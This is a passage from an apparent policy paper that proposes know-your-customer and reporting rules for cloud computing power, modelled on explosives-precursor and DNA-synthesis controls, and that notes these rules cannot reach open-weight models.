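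That office could follow the model of the explosives rules and serve as a national contact point, taking reports from cloud firms and model developers around the clock. It could also compare reports from different firms, which no single provider can do. A 24-hour reporting deadline makes more sense for computing power than for chemicals, because a provider can suspend a suspicious account while officials investigate, but a shop cannot recover a chemical it has already sold. Reports would need to concern specific warning signs, such as a hidden owner or a group of linked accounts, or the office would receive too many about ordinary business.

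Exemptions keep the burden of controls tolerable, but they need a test that sellers can apply. A shop can tell whether a bottle of hydrogen peroxide is exempt by reading the concentration on the label. A cloud firm has no comparable way to tell whether a job is for a recommender system, which the US rental rule exempts. Exemptions based on the number of chips or the length of the rental would be easier to check than those based on purpose, though they would also exempt some small jobs that are harmful.

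A government could also attach conditions to its funding, as the American DNA policy does. It could require the universities and contractors it funds to rent computing power only from firms that check their customers and accept outside tests of those checks. This would probably need less new law than a rule for the whole market, but firms with no publicly funded customers could ignore it, as they can with the DNA policy.

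None of these methods stops people from using a model whose weights are already public. Controls on the materials they would need next, such as synthetic DNA, may still work. A DNA supplier can refuse a dangerous order whether the customer designed the sequence with a closed model, an open one or no AI at all. *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (FAI, 2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter in June 2026 calling for mandatory DNA screening. FAI, a think tank, helped organise the letter.
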